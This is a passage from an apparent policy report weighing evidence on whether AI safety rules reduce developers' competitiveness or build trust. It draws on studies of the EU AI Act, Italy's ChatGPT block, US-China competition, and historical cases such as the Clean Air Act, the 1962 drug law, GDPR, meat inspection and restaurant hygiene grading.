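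The same paper tracks an index of AI hiring in 27 countries. The median was negative from 2021 to 2023, then rose to 6.8 in 2024 and about 8 in 2025, higher than before the slump. The AI Act became law in 2024, but the paper doesn't test its effect on hiring. A supporter could say that hiring took off under regulation, and an opponent could say that it would have grown faster without the Act. The worldwide excitement that followed ChatGPT is an obvious alternative explanation for the rise.

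A better test would compare launch dates in the EU with those in Britain, which is outside the AI Act but has similar incomes and many of the same sellers. If the EU's delay relative to Britain grew after August 2025, and grew most for models with the heaviest duties, the Act would be the likely cause. Researchers would still have to separate its effect from that of the privacy and competition laws that also apply to these companies.

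### Italy's block on ChatGPT

For about four weeks in April 2023, people in Italy could not use ChatGPT because the country's privacy regulator had objected to it. The block was sudden and applied only in Italy, so economists could compare programmers there with those elsewhere, before and after. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the block, the change in Italy would have been the same as in the other countries.

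Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Without ChatGPT, experienced Italian programmers became less productive at routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that programmers who belonged to an organisation were half as likely to release software in the first two business days, and then recovered.

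*Beyond Code* (2025) found a clearer loss, an 8.7 percent drop in programmers' productivity immediately after the block. The effect on those who lost access may have been larger, because some Italians kept their access by using software that hid their location.

The studies disagree about who suffered, but both found that losing access harmed some users within days. They measured the effect on customers, not on OpenAI, and they studied ChatGPT in 2023, when people had been using it for only a few months. Losing an agent that does a day's work at a time would presumably do more harm today. But safety duties rarely take away a product that people already rely on, so Italy's experience is more relevant to emergency powers that let a government block a model than to testing or auditing.

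### Whether slowing American developers slows Chinese ones

The AI Futures Project claims that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones. It puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American work stopped. With a six-month lead, each month of pause would therefore shrink the lead by half a month on average, instead of the full month if Chinese developers needed nothing from American ones.

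The group adds that American developers can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so racing ahead may only give China a better model to steal. Developers that slowed down while improving their security could end up with a larger lead when it mattered most. If that failed and China drew level, the United States could speed up again.

Kyle Chan told the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in written testimony that China's copying is serious, but that it can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain China's progress. Chinese laboratories also publish innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine.

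An even better reply is that developers can obstruct copying without slowing down. Anthropic described stronger defences against copying in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six. If the defences work, the United States gets the benefit that the AI Futures Project wants from a slowdown without having to slow down. But a later slowdown would then reduce the American lead more, since Chinese developers would depend less on American work.

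The coming year may settle some of this. If Chinese progress slows sharply once the copying stops, that would suggest the dependence was real. But the cause of a slowdown would be hard to isolate, because Washington tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies in the same months. Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases because of the tighter rules.

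### The case against deregulating to win

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), law professor Gilad Abiri argues against the idea that a country should give up safety rules to win the AI race. He calls this idea the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it depends on three false assumptions: that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers down substantially, and that the lead makes the country safer.

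He cites the narrowing performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months, as evidence that a lead doesn't last. If an advantage disappears that quickly, a country that drops its safeguards gives up long-term protection for a lead of a few months. If every country does the same, all of them end up with dangerous systems and none stays ahead.

However, the gap between closed and open models has not kept closing. According to Mozilla's figures from a public ranking of chatbots, closed models were 8 percent ahead in January 2024, level with open ones in February 2025, and 3.3 percent ahead again in March 2026. Even a short lead can be valuable, because a developer earns most from a model while it is the best available. If AI soon does most AI research, a lead of a few months could become decisive.

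Abiri's second point, that good rules can speed up innovation, relies heavily on companies' own reports and older research about environmental rules. China's experience supports it weakly, since Sheehan claims only that the country's rules were compatible with progress.

If abilities spread within months, as Abiri assumes, strict rules in one country can't contain dangerous ones for long, which is the hardest objection to his argument. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that a new open-weight model from Zhipu could build cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone with a few thousand dollars of compute can remove such a model's safeguards. The Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* cites the new Chinese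 models as a reason for Americans to stop worrying and build.

But that doesn't follow either. Five months is long enough to repair a lot of software if developers use the time to warn the people who maintain it. Deregulating American developers would not restrain the Chinese model, and would only bring the next dangerous ability sooner. Abiri has the stronger argument here, although it shows only that racing is a poor route to safety, not that rules cost developers nothing.

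### Rules on access to a market

How a safety rule affects competition depends on whether it applies to companies located in a country or to products sold there. A rule on products binds foreign sellers too, so it puts domestic developers at a disadvantage only in their sales abroad.

China's approval rules have been harder on foreign companies. Apple waited two years to offer its AI features on Chinese iPhones and got permission only in July 2026, according to The Business Times' *Apple gets approval for iPhone AI in China with Alibaba, Baidu*. It had to add a filter built with Alibaba's technology, and it had finished that work a year before the approval. The delay gave Chinese phone makers a long head start. Rules that seem to burden domestic industry can also protect it, which is one more reason China's developers did well under them.

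A market-access rule works only if sellers would rather comply than leave. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU if regulation was too strict, according to a Reuters report that Abiri cites. Sellers are much less likely to abandon 450 million Europeans than a small country, so the EU and the United States have power that most governments lack because of their size. Compliance can still shift business towards the largest companies. Mint notes that in China the costs favour rich companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

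The American state laws are meant to be rules of this kind, but in practice they miss Chinese developers, the rivals that cause the most concern. ChinaTalk found that as of 20 October no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the laws' threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. A Chinese developer whose model is a few months behind the frontier can therefore compete for customers in California without any of the duties that Anthropic and OpenAI have there. This puts the American companies at only a small disadvantage, because the duties cost little, but the disadvantage would become serious if a state required a minimum level of safety spending and kept the same threshold.

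China's commerce ministry has drafted a wider definition. In October 2026 it proposed requiring licences to export frontier AI technology, covering any model that passes 10²⁶ operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on some measure. Four Chinese models already have that many parameters. An American law with similar tests would cover the strongest Chinese models, though "top ten on some measure" is so vague that it could cause years of legal disputes.

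Open-weight models also make it harder to apply a safety duty equally, because an American business can download a Chinese model, adapt it and sell it under another name without involving a foreign company. The law would have to bind whoever offers the model to customers, and that business may know little about how the original developer trained it. The House chairmen propose a list of the AI components in each product, which would at least show where a model came from. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

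China may limit competition from its own AI developers before the United States does. If the Chinese licensing rules become final and officials enforce them strictly, American companies could lose access to the newest Chinese models, though those already published would remain available. American developers under a safety law would then face less competition from cheap foreign rivals, and companies that had switched to Chinese models to save money would look for a replacement.

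## What regulation did to competitiveness in other industries

AI safety rules are too new to show how regulated developers fare over decades. Since 1962, American drug companies have had to prove that new drugs work, and American factories have faced strict air pollution limits since the 1970s. Economists have studied both sets of rules for long enough to measure how much they hurt competitiveness. They have also studied the European privacy law that took effect in 2018.

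### Two rival predictions

According to the pollution haven hypothesis, strict rules drive dirty industries to places with looser ones. A company under stricter rules has higher costs than an otherwise identical competitor, so it loses sales and eventually builds its next factory elsewhere. Opponents of American AI laws make much the same argument about China.

Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, argued that well-designed rules can leave a company better off than foreign rivals without them. Managers have limited attention and overlook ways to save money, and a strict rule makes them look. The Robbins Company, a jewellery maker in Massachusetts, faced closure for breaking the limits on its waste water. It spent $220,000 on a system that recycled the water, less than half the price of an ordinary treatment plant, and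 saved more than $115,000 a year. At a dye plant in New Jersey, the changes that Ciba-Geigy made to meet new standards raised output by 40 percent and saved $740,000 a year. (A footnote adds that the plant later closed.)

These are hand-picked successes, and Porter and van der Linde conceded that nobody had yet tabulated such savings across industry. Karen Palmer and two fellow economists replied that American pollution control cost $102 billion in 1992, while the estimated savings came to less than $2 billion, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*

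Economists now distinguish two forms of Porter's claim. The weak form is that good rules lead companies to innovate more, and the strong form is that this innovation more than repays the cost of the rules, so the regulated company is more competitive. Only the strong form contradicts the pollution haven hypothesis. A law could lead an AI developer to do a great deal of new safety research, as the weak form predicts, and the developer could still lose customers to a less restricted rival.

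### American factories under the Clean Air Act

The US Clean Air Act gives economists an unusually good comparison. When a county's air exceeds the federal limit for a pollutant, factories there that emit it face much stricter rules than similar factories in counties that meet the limit. Because the limit is national and air quality depends heavily on the weather, whether a county exceeds it has little to do with how well the county's industry was doing beforehand.

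In *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012) used nearly 1.2 million yearly observations of factories from 1972 to 1993 to measure total factor productivity, the output a factory gets from a given amount of labour, capital and materials. Among polluting factories that stayed open, stricter environmental rules were associated with a fall in productivity of about 2.6 percent.

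That figure is too low for two reasons. Some factories raised their prices, which made their output look larger in dollars, and the worst-hit factories closed and dropped out of the data. After correcting for both, Greenstone and his co-authors put the loss at 4.8 percent. *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Picker, 2013) reports that this came to about $21 billion a year in 2010 dollars, or 8.8 percent of manufacturing profits. That amount does not include the value of cleaner air to the people breathing it.

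Nearly all of the fall in productivity came in the first year of strict status, and one year of that status still affected productivity two years later. So the rules seem to have caused a single drop that lasted a while, not a loss that grew each year. Ozone rules reduced productivity the most, while factories under strict carbon monoxide rules, especially refineries, became more productive.

A 4.8 percent loss of productivity would be a modest handicap in the two-lab contest described earlier, where each lab's odds depend on its resources raised to a power. If a safety law caused that loss at one of two equal labs, that lab's chance of winning would fall from 50 percent to 49 percent with a power of 1, and to 45 percent with a power of 4.

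### Trade, jobs and moving away

Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, reviewed two decades of research on companies that compete under unequal environmental rules. The table gives some of the effects they report.

| Outcome | Comparison | Effect of stricter rules or higher costs |
|---|---|---|
| US net imports from Mexico | Industries with different pollution-control costs, 1977–86 | 0.4% more for each 1% rise in costs |
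| Trade among 42 countries | Pairs with different gaps in energy prices, 1996–2011 | 0.2% more imports for a 10% wider gap |
| Manufacturing jobs | Strictly and less strictly regulated US counties, 1972–87 | About 590,000 fewer in the strict counties |
| Foreign assets of US multinationals | Companies in strict and other counties | 5.3% higher |
| Factories moving in | Strict and other counties in New York State, 1980–90 | Nearly 63% fewer |

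The 590,000 jobs were 3.4 percent of American manufacturing employment, and some of them probably moved to other counties instead of disappearing. Dechezleprêtre and Sato conclude that strict rules do some short-run harm to trade, jobs and productivity, mostly in a few energy-intensive industries. Transport costs, the quality of local workers and closeness to customers matter far more to where companies produce.

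The New York result is much larger than the rest, probably because moving was easy. A factory that chose the next county kept the same customers and could hire from many of the same towns. Arik Levinson compared whole states instead and found no systematic effect on where companies put new plants.

A frontier AI developer can't easily move its data centres and researchers abroad, but its customers can switch to a foreign model in an afternoon. Transport costs protected regulated cement makers from foreign competitors, but they don't protect AI developers, because a model's answers cost nothing to ship. Any pollution-haven effect in AI would therefore consist mainly of customers switching to foreign models rather than developers moving abroad.

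The size of the cost relative to revenue matters too. American manufacturers spent an average of 0.4 percent of their revenue on environmental compliance in 2005, and paper, steel and oil companies spent about 1 percent. The $50 million a year allowed earlier for complying with California's law, a generous estimate, would be about 0.1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, so the mild results for factories are a fair guide to the effect of such a law's direct cost. They can't be extended to a safety spending floor of 25 percent of compute spending, because the extra $1.15 billion a quarter would have been about 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue, ten times the share that steelmakers spent on environmental compliance.

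Newer research on Europe's carbon market, which makes power stations and factories hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, is more reassuring than the Clean Air Act studies. OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts* reports that the scheme cut emissions by 10 percent between 2005 and 2012 and either improved companies' economic results or had no detectable effect on them. Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, found cuts of 14 to 16 percent among regulated manufacturers and no sign that these manufacturers had shrunk or shifted work to unregulated companies. But European governments gave factories many of their permits free. A government that wanted the same result for AI might have to pay for some of the safety work.

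### More innovation without more profit

Strong evidence supports the weak form of Porter's claim, that environmental regulation spurs innovation. Companies in the European carbon market innovated 30 percent more in low-carbon technology than a control group, according to research that Dechezleprêtre and Sato cite. Higher fuel prices also led carmakers to patent more electric and hybrid designs.

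Some of this innovation replaced other innovation. The carmakers' new work on clean cars almost entirely replaced work on petrol and diesel engines. American paper mills that had to invest in pollution control invested less in raising productivity. The carbon market study found no such substitution, so a rule can add to a company's total research. But the paper mills seem the closer comparison for a safety law that draws on the same engineers and chips as capability research.

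Dechezleprêtre and Sato found no good evidence for the strong form of the Porter hypothesis, that regulation prompts enough innovation to more than repay its cost. Researchers who traced the effect of rules on innovation, and of innovation on profit, found that the innovation recovered only part of the cost. A few cases are encouraging. Refineries around Los Angeles, under some of the country's strictest air pollution rules, became less productive at first and then overtook refineries elsewhere. In a study of 60,000 companies in 23 countries, the most productive ones gained from tighter rules and the less productive ones lost. Nobody has tested whether a country that regulates early gains a lasting lead over those that regulate later, which is the result that would most help supporters of an American AI law.

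OpenAI's work on InstructGPT brought this kind of benefit, but no law had required it. Porter's argument depends on companies having missed profitable improvements, and AI developers whose teams compete for chips have probably missed fewer of them than a jewellery maker with a waste-water problem.

### The drug law of 1962

Rules that delay a product worry AI developers more than rules that add a percent to its cost, and the best-studied case of such delay is American drug regulation. Before 1962, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could keep a new drug off the market only if it decided, before a deadline, that the maker had not shown the drug to be safe. That year, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments abolished the deadline and required proof that the drug worked. Companies also had to submit their plans before testing a drug on people, and their advertisements could claim only effects that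 the FDA had accepted.

Congress passed the new law after thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe, but the law was aimed mainly at drugs that wasted patients' money. The FDA had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how many fewer new drugs companies introduced because of the law. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he fitted an equation relating the number of new compounds to the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. If the same relationship had continued after 1962, companies would have introduced about 41 new compounds a year, but they introduced only 16.

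Peltzman thought most of the drugs that the law kept off the market would have been useful. For 1970, he valued the benefits patients had lost at $300 million to $400 million a year, plus $50 million because old drugs faced less price competition. He estimated that patients had saved at most $100 million to $150 million by not buying useless drugs, and he cut that estimate by more than half because buyers had abandoned such drugs on their own before the law. On balance, the law was like a 5 to 10 percent tax on Americans' drug spending.

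One of Peltzman's own comparisons supports the law more than his conclusion does. Using the American Medical Association's drug reviews, he marked every drug that might be ineffective or no better than a cheaper one. These made up 20 percent of the reviewed drugs from 1960–62 and 10 percent of those from 1964–70. The risk that the pattern was due to chance was about 7 percent, which Peltzman considered too high to count the drop as an improvement. With only 174 drugs to compare, he could easily have missed a real improvement.

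### How much of the fall was due to the law

*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) points out a more serious weakness in Peltzman's estimate. He blamed the law for the entire gap between the number of new drugs he forecast and the actual number. But chemists may have already found the easy drugs, thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious, and better tests for side effects had made research more expensive everywhere. All of these would have reduced the number of new drugs even without the law.

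A comparison with Britain offers a way to separate them. Britain had a strong drug industry and the same scientific knowledge, and it suffered more from thalidomide, but it did not require formal proof that drugs worked until 1971. The table shows how much each country's industry spent on research per new drug it discovered and launched at home, calculated by inverting the productivity figures from Grabowski and colleagues.

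| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | $4.3 million | $2.5 million |
| 1962–66 | $18.5 million | $4.3 million |
| 1966–70 | $25.6 million | $6.9 million |
| 1970–74 | $34.5 million | $16.4 million |

(In 1963 dollars, using research spending from about five years before each launch.)

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the cost of a new drug rose almost sixfold in the United States and almost threefold in Britain. The British increase shows that the American law was not the only cause, but the American increase was about twice as large. After Britain also began to require proof, its costs more than doubled, while American costs rose by about a third.

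In their full analysis, Grabowski and colleagues reach a similar answer, estimating that the law multiplied the cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3 in its first decade, which was more than a third of the total increase. They tried to err on the low side. Some of the British increase was also due to regulation, because Britain had introduced its own safety reviews in 1963 and British companies that wanted to sell in America had to meet American standards. The main weakness is that they had British figures for only two years before the American law.

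According to rough data, the average time the FDA took to approve a new compound rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes most regulation, notes that new drugs for high blood pressure kept appearing in Britain from 1963 to 1973 while the FDA approved none. Some Americans presumably died of strokes that those drugs would have prevented.

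Later evidence also suggests that the length of the wait for approval matters. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2022) found that after the FDA made it easier to sell generic drugs in 2017, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. He calculates that the fast approval of vaccines in 2020 had enormous net benefits.

Nonetheless, the law did not ruin the American drug industry. Peltzman concluded that it had not hurt producers, since those with drugs already on sale faced fewer new competitors. Foreign companies had to pass the same review to sell in the United States, and the FDA usually required them to repeat their trials there. But American companies increasingly launched new drugs in Britain first, and by the 1970s they were doing more of their research abroad, which fits the pollution haven hypothesis.

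### Whether proof made new drugs more valuable

Compulsory proof might also have helped drug companies by making doctors and patients trust new drugs more. Katz (2007) argues this in *Pharmaceutical Lemons* by applying Akerlof's account of second-hand cars to medicine. In the nineteenth century, the few makers of medicines that worked had no good way to distinguish themselves from quacks. The seller of the Carbolic Smoke Ball advertised a reward for anyone who caught influenza despite using it as directed, and in 1892 an English court made him pay a customer who had. He then doubled the reward and extended it to 18 more ailments. Katz argues that brands, guarantees and lawsuits cannot easily replace an official check, so FDA approval makes a drug more valuable and may even encourage companies to develop more drugs.

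Katz does not estimate the size of this benefit. Peltzman had considered the same possibility in a footnote. He reasoned that if buyers had badly wanted independent proof, the law would have raised demand by more than it raised costs, and companies would have launched more drugs. They launched far fewer, so any gain in trust was smaller than the cost of the proof.

Sales figures also suggest that the new proof did not make doctors much keener on new drugs. Grabowski and colleagues give the sales of new drugs in their first three years, from which each drug's market share can be calculated. The average share was about 0.09 percent for drugs launched in 1957–61 and in 1962–66, and 0.07 percent for those launched in 1967–71. If doctors had become much keener, the average share should have risen, especially since each new drug had fewer others to compete against.

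That is evidence against a large gain in trust from the 1962 law, but not from drug regulation as a whole. The United States had had a federal drug law since 1906 and compulsory safety reviews since 1938. Trust may have risen most when the early laws drove out quack remedies, and by 1962 doctors may have trusted new drugs about as much as they ever would. AI is closer to the earlier stage, since most American developers have never needed approval to sell a model, so the first rules could raise trust more than the 1962 law did. Greater trust could also have raised sales of old and new drugs together, which would not show up in market shares.

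Medical devices offer more support for compulsory testing. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) studied stents, the small tubes that hold heart arteries open, in the United States and in the EU, which required less testing before sale. More testing delayed new stents, but it meant doctors didn't have to find the bad ones by using them. Grennan and Town concluded that American requirements were close to the level that gave patients and companies the greatest combined benefit.

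Like the drug industry, frontier AI has a few large companies that spend heavily on research and sell products whose worst dangers customers can't judge. The biggest difference is the effect of delay. A drug company could wait an extra 20 months and still sell its drug for many years, but an AI developer that waited that long would fall behind by twice the largest estimate of the current gap between Chinese and American models. Clinical trials are also a large part of the cost of a drug, while tests of AI models have so far cost a tiny fraction of what training does. A government that copied the FDA's demand for proof but answered within weeks would impose much less of the cost that Peltzman measured.

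### Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to companies anywhere in the world that offer products to people in the EU and handle their personal data. Companies need a legal basis for using the data, such as consent, and risk fines of up to 4 percent of their worldwide revenue. The GDPR is a closer match for AI regulation than the rules for steel or medicine are, because it covers software that companies sell across borders and update every few weeks.

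Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users, so their exit alone may have done users little harm. They worry more about the apps that were never launched, since developers can't tell in advance which ones will become hits. Because the store is global, they had to compare it mainly with its own past, so anything else that changed for app developers in 2018, when GDPR took effect, could be part of the result.

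Investment studies have a better comparison group. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States. After the law took effect, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 percent relative to the United States, and the average deal size fell by 39.6 percent on the same basis. If investors moved money from Europe to America, these figures exaggerate Europe's loss, because each move lowers the EU figure and raises the American one. Such a shift would still be a clear loss of competitiveness, and the closest parallel in this research on software to a pollution haven, a country that attracts polluting industries with weaker environmental rules.

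In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used a large cloud-computing provider's records to compare existing EU companies with similar American ones after the GDPR took effect. The EU companies cut the data they stored by 26 percent and their computing by 15 percent, about what one would expect if the law had made data 20 percent more expensive. A similar cost increase would affect companies that train AI models more than most others.

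These studies measured what the law cost businesses, but none tested whether Europeans used online services more because they felt better protected. They therefore provide a lot of evidence on the competitiveness claim and almost none on the trust claim.

The privacy law also differs from a frontier safety law in which companies it covers. It applied to millions of businesses, including many with no lawyer and no interest in privacy, and most of the apps that disappeared belonged to small developers. The state AI laws put their heaviest duties on a few large developers, and the paperwork will not put them out of business.

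### Whether fixed costs favoured large firms

All three kinds of regulation made it harder for newcomers to enter the market. When Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, certification and testing added $5 million to $10 million to the cost of building a new cement plant, while cement makers' running costs did not change, according to research that Dechezleprêtre and Sato cite. They also report that factories in strictly regulated counties grew more slowly but were less likely to close, possibly because the rules kept new competitors out.

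Drug companies responded to the 1962 law by aiming at bigger markets. Peltzman found that the typical market segment that gained an important new drug accounted for 3.5 percent of all prescriptions, up from 1.8 percent before the law. When proving that a drug works costs the same for a rare disease as for a common one, companies drop drugs for the rare disease first. Developers under an expensive testing rule might likewise drop specialized models with few customers before general ones.

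The clearest measurement of concentration comes from *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023), which followed more than 27,000 websites before and after the EU's privacy law took effect. Within a week, the sites were using 15 percent fewer outside suppliers, such as companies that place advertisements or count visitors, when serving visitors from the EU. They mostly kept the large suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

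Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, compared companies worldwide that depended more on European customers with companies that depended less on them. Profits at the more dependent companies fell by about 8 percent and sales by about 2 percent. Small firms suffered most of the damage, and large technology companies suffered little.

Revenue thresholds protect small AI developers from most of this, but not a company that has just crossed the threshold. An auditor's fee of a few million dollars would hardly matter to a company that can afford to train a frontier model, but a long wait for approval might. In 2025 Anthropic was losing at least $670 million a month on its operations, and a company in that position could lose its investors' support during a delay that a richer rival could survive. The privacy law's effect on concentration among website suppliers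 mostly faded because new suppliers could win back customers within months, but if a safety law drove out one of the few frontier developers, a replacement would need billions of dollars of compute before it could start.

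## Whether safety rules built public trust in other industries

The American drug law of 1962 seems to have done little to increase sales of new medicines, but by then doctors had relied on a drug regulator for decades. Meat, restaurant meals, air travel, toys and nuclear power provide more varied evidence. In each of these industries, people had reason to fear the product, and records exist of both what they bought and what they told pollsters.

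### Meat with a government stamp

In 1880 Germany banned most American pork. German doctors had traced trichinosis, a sometimes fatal disease, to tiny worms in undercooked pork, and inspectors found the worms in about 4 percent of American pork products. Spiekermann (2010), in *Dangerous Meat*, reports that German pigs carried the worms about as often, but still thinks the ban was mainly about health. Other European countries also banned American pork, and American meat exports fell by almost half in a year.

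The big Chicago meatpackers were slow to support federal inspection of exports, because it would look like an admission that their meat was unsafe. They changed their minds when they realized that a government stamp could attract buyers. A representative of Armour, one of the largest packers, later said that "the inspection acts as a guarantee by the government that they contain no disease". An 1890 law did not persuade Germany to lift its import ban, so in 1891 Congress passed a stricter law that made inspection of exported meat compulsory. Germany lifted the ban that year. The export figures below are from Newman's *Playing the Defense* (2024).

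| Year | US meat exports | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1881 | $134 million | European bans spreading |
| 1882 | $69 million | Bans in force |
| 1889 | $59 million | Before the inspection laws |
| 1900 | $114 million | Nine years after the 1891 law |
| 1906 | $115 million | Scandal over Chicago meat, second inspection law |
| 1914 | $68 million | Eight years after the second law |
| 1919 | $698 million | European demand after the First World War |

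American meat exports nearly doubled between 1889 and 1900, and the stamp let packers charge an extra eighth to a quarter of a cent for their products. But total American exports also nearly doubled in those years. Germany had lifted its ban partly because the United States put pressure on German sugar, and after 1903 it shut American meat out again by making its own inspections prohibitively expensive.

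Fear of the worms had certainly reduced sales. German imports of American pork peaked in 1873 and 1874 and then fell, years before the ban, and Spiekermann attributes this partly to growing awareness of the disease. It is much less clear that the stamp reduced the fear. German towns inspected some of the stamped pork a second time and found infected meat, which the press and officials discussed over and over. (German inspectors were hardly perfect either. More than 30 percent of German trichinosis cases came from meat they had passed.)

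The packers also got their guarantee cheaply, because taxpayers paid the inspectors. The packers' main cost was the diseased animals they had to throw away. The 1891 law is therefore better evidence for government-funded certificates than for mandatory safety spending, such as the audits that AI developers in Illinois will have to pay for.

In 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy Chicago slaughterhouses, and meat sales dropped. Congress responded by extending compulsory inspection to meat sold across state lines. The packers defeated a version of the bill that would have made them pay for the inspections. Meat exports did not recover until the First World War. A growing American population and a shortage of livestock had also left less meat to export, so Newman seems to overstate the novel's effect by blaming it for the whole fall to 1914.

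The largest packers did well after 1906, but mainly because they had fewer competitors. The number of companies packing meat for interstate sale fell from 923 to 300 in four years, and Armour's profits rose from 6 to over 9 percent of its net worth. Newman is a fellow of the Mises Institute, which opposes most regulation, and sets out to show that the packers turned both laws to their own advantage. Others disagree about the motives. *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (Libecap, 1991) traces the 1891 law partly to small slaughterhouses and farmers who feared the packers, while *The “Tuberculous Cattle Trust”* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2004) argues that federal rules on diseased cattle arose from genuine health concerns. The export figures give no sign that the 1906 law won back foreign customers, whatever the motives behind it.

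### Posting the results of restaurant inspections

Los Angeles provides a much clearer test because it separates the effect of safety work from the effect of telling customers about it. The county had inspected restaurant kitchens for years, but diners rarely saw the results. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. Two months later inspectors began giving each restaurant a letter grade on a card, and one city after another required restaurants to display it in the window.

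Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), used tax records to track the revenue of 13,544 restaurants before and after the introduction of hygiene grade cards. Before the cards, a restaurant that improved its hygiene score gained no extra revenue. Once posting was compulsory, a restaurant with an A took in 5.7 percent more than before the cards, or almost $15,000 a year on average. A restaurant with a B took in 0.7 percent more, and one with a C took in 1 percent less. Inspectors arrived at random times, so restaurants still waiting for their first card served as a comparison group.

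Restaurants had to meet a hygiene code both before and after 1998, but spending money on a clean kitchen did not attract customers until they could see the grade on a card in the window. The safety frameworks that frontier developers publish are more like the old inspection reports than those cards.

Some of the gain for A-grade restaurants probably came from other restaurants. If diners left restaurants that had no grade card yet, the comparison exaggerates the benefit. But Jin and Leslie found that restaurant employment in Los Angeles rose relative to other counties, which suggests people were also eating out more.

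Results from New York, which introduced restaurant grades in 2010, are less encouraging. City officials cited a 9.3 percent rise in restaurant sales in the first year as evidence that the grades were good for business, according to Food Poisoning Bulletin's *NYC Gives Its Eatery Grading System High Marks*. Meltzer, Rothbart and colleagues (2017), in *What are the Financial Implications of Public Quality Disclosure*, also found a gain when they compared sales before and after. The gain became a loss when they added ungraded food and entertainment businesses as a comparison group, and the average effect in their fuller analysis was about zero. The city was recovering from a recession in 2010, so sales would presumably have grown without the grades.

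In New York, however, grades did affect individual restaurants. A study of more than 15,000 of them, whose abstract appears in barfblog's *What a difference a grade makes*, found that an A raised revenue relative to a B and a C lowered it. The two studies suggest that customers moved to cleaner restaurants without spending more on restaurants overall. A similar rule could benefit safer AI developers even if it didn't increase AI adoption.

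Meltzer and colleagues also found that revenue grew more slowly at graded restaurants close to suburban counties that had no grades. This resembles the competitiveness claim, because restaurants under the rule did worse where customers could easily reach competitors outside it. Perhaps some diners who saw a B grade chose an ungraded suburban restaurant instead.

The best-known result from Los Angeles has not held up well. Jin and Leslie reported that the cards cut hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20 percent, and supporters of restaurant grading cited this in policy debates around the world. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state a few years before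 the cards were introduced, so admissions in Los Angeles were already falling from a peak. They also found the same apparent effect when they applied the original method to other southern counties, which had not changed their grading rules.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, maintained that admissions fell relative to northern and central California. They accepted that admissions had not fallen significantly relative to the rest of the south, and suggested that the Los Angeles cards might have improved hygiene there too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that any such effect should have been strongest in Los Angeles and reached its neighbours gradually, whereas admissions fell everywhere at once. Safer egg production is the more convincing explanation, because the outbreak seems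 to have come mainly from one egg ranch and egg producers had since adopted stricter safety measures.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the revenue figures, so the cards may have changed where people ate without making them healthier. Inspectors had also become more generous. After 1998, an improbable number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest mark that earns an A. The Transparency Policy Project reports that the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58 percent at the start to 83 percent by 2003. Some of that increase was real improvement, but a grade that nearly every restaurant gets does little to help customers choose where to eat. AI auditors who depend on developers for work could easily become more generous too.

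### Air travel

Airlines hardly ever advertise that they are safer than their competitors. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety* explains that this is mostly because passengers could not tell which airline is safer, so airlines of the same type in the same region end up with statistically indistinguishable safety records.

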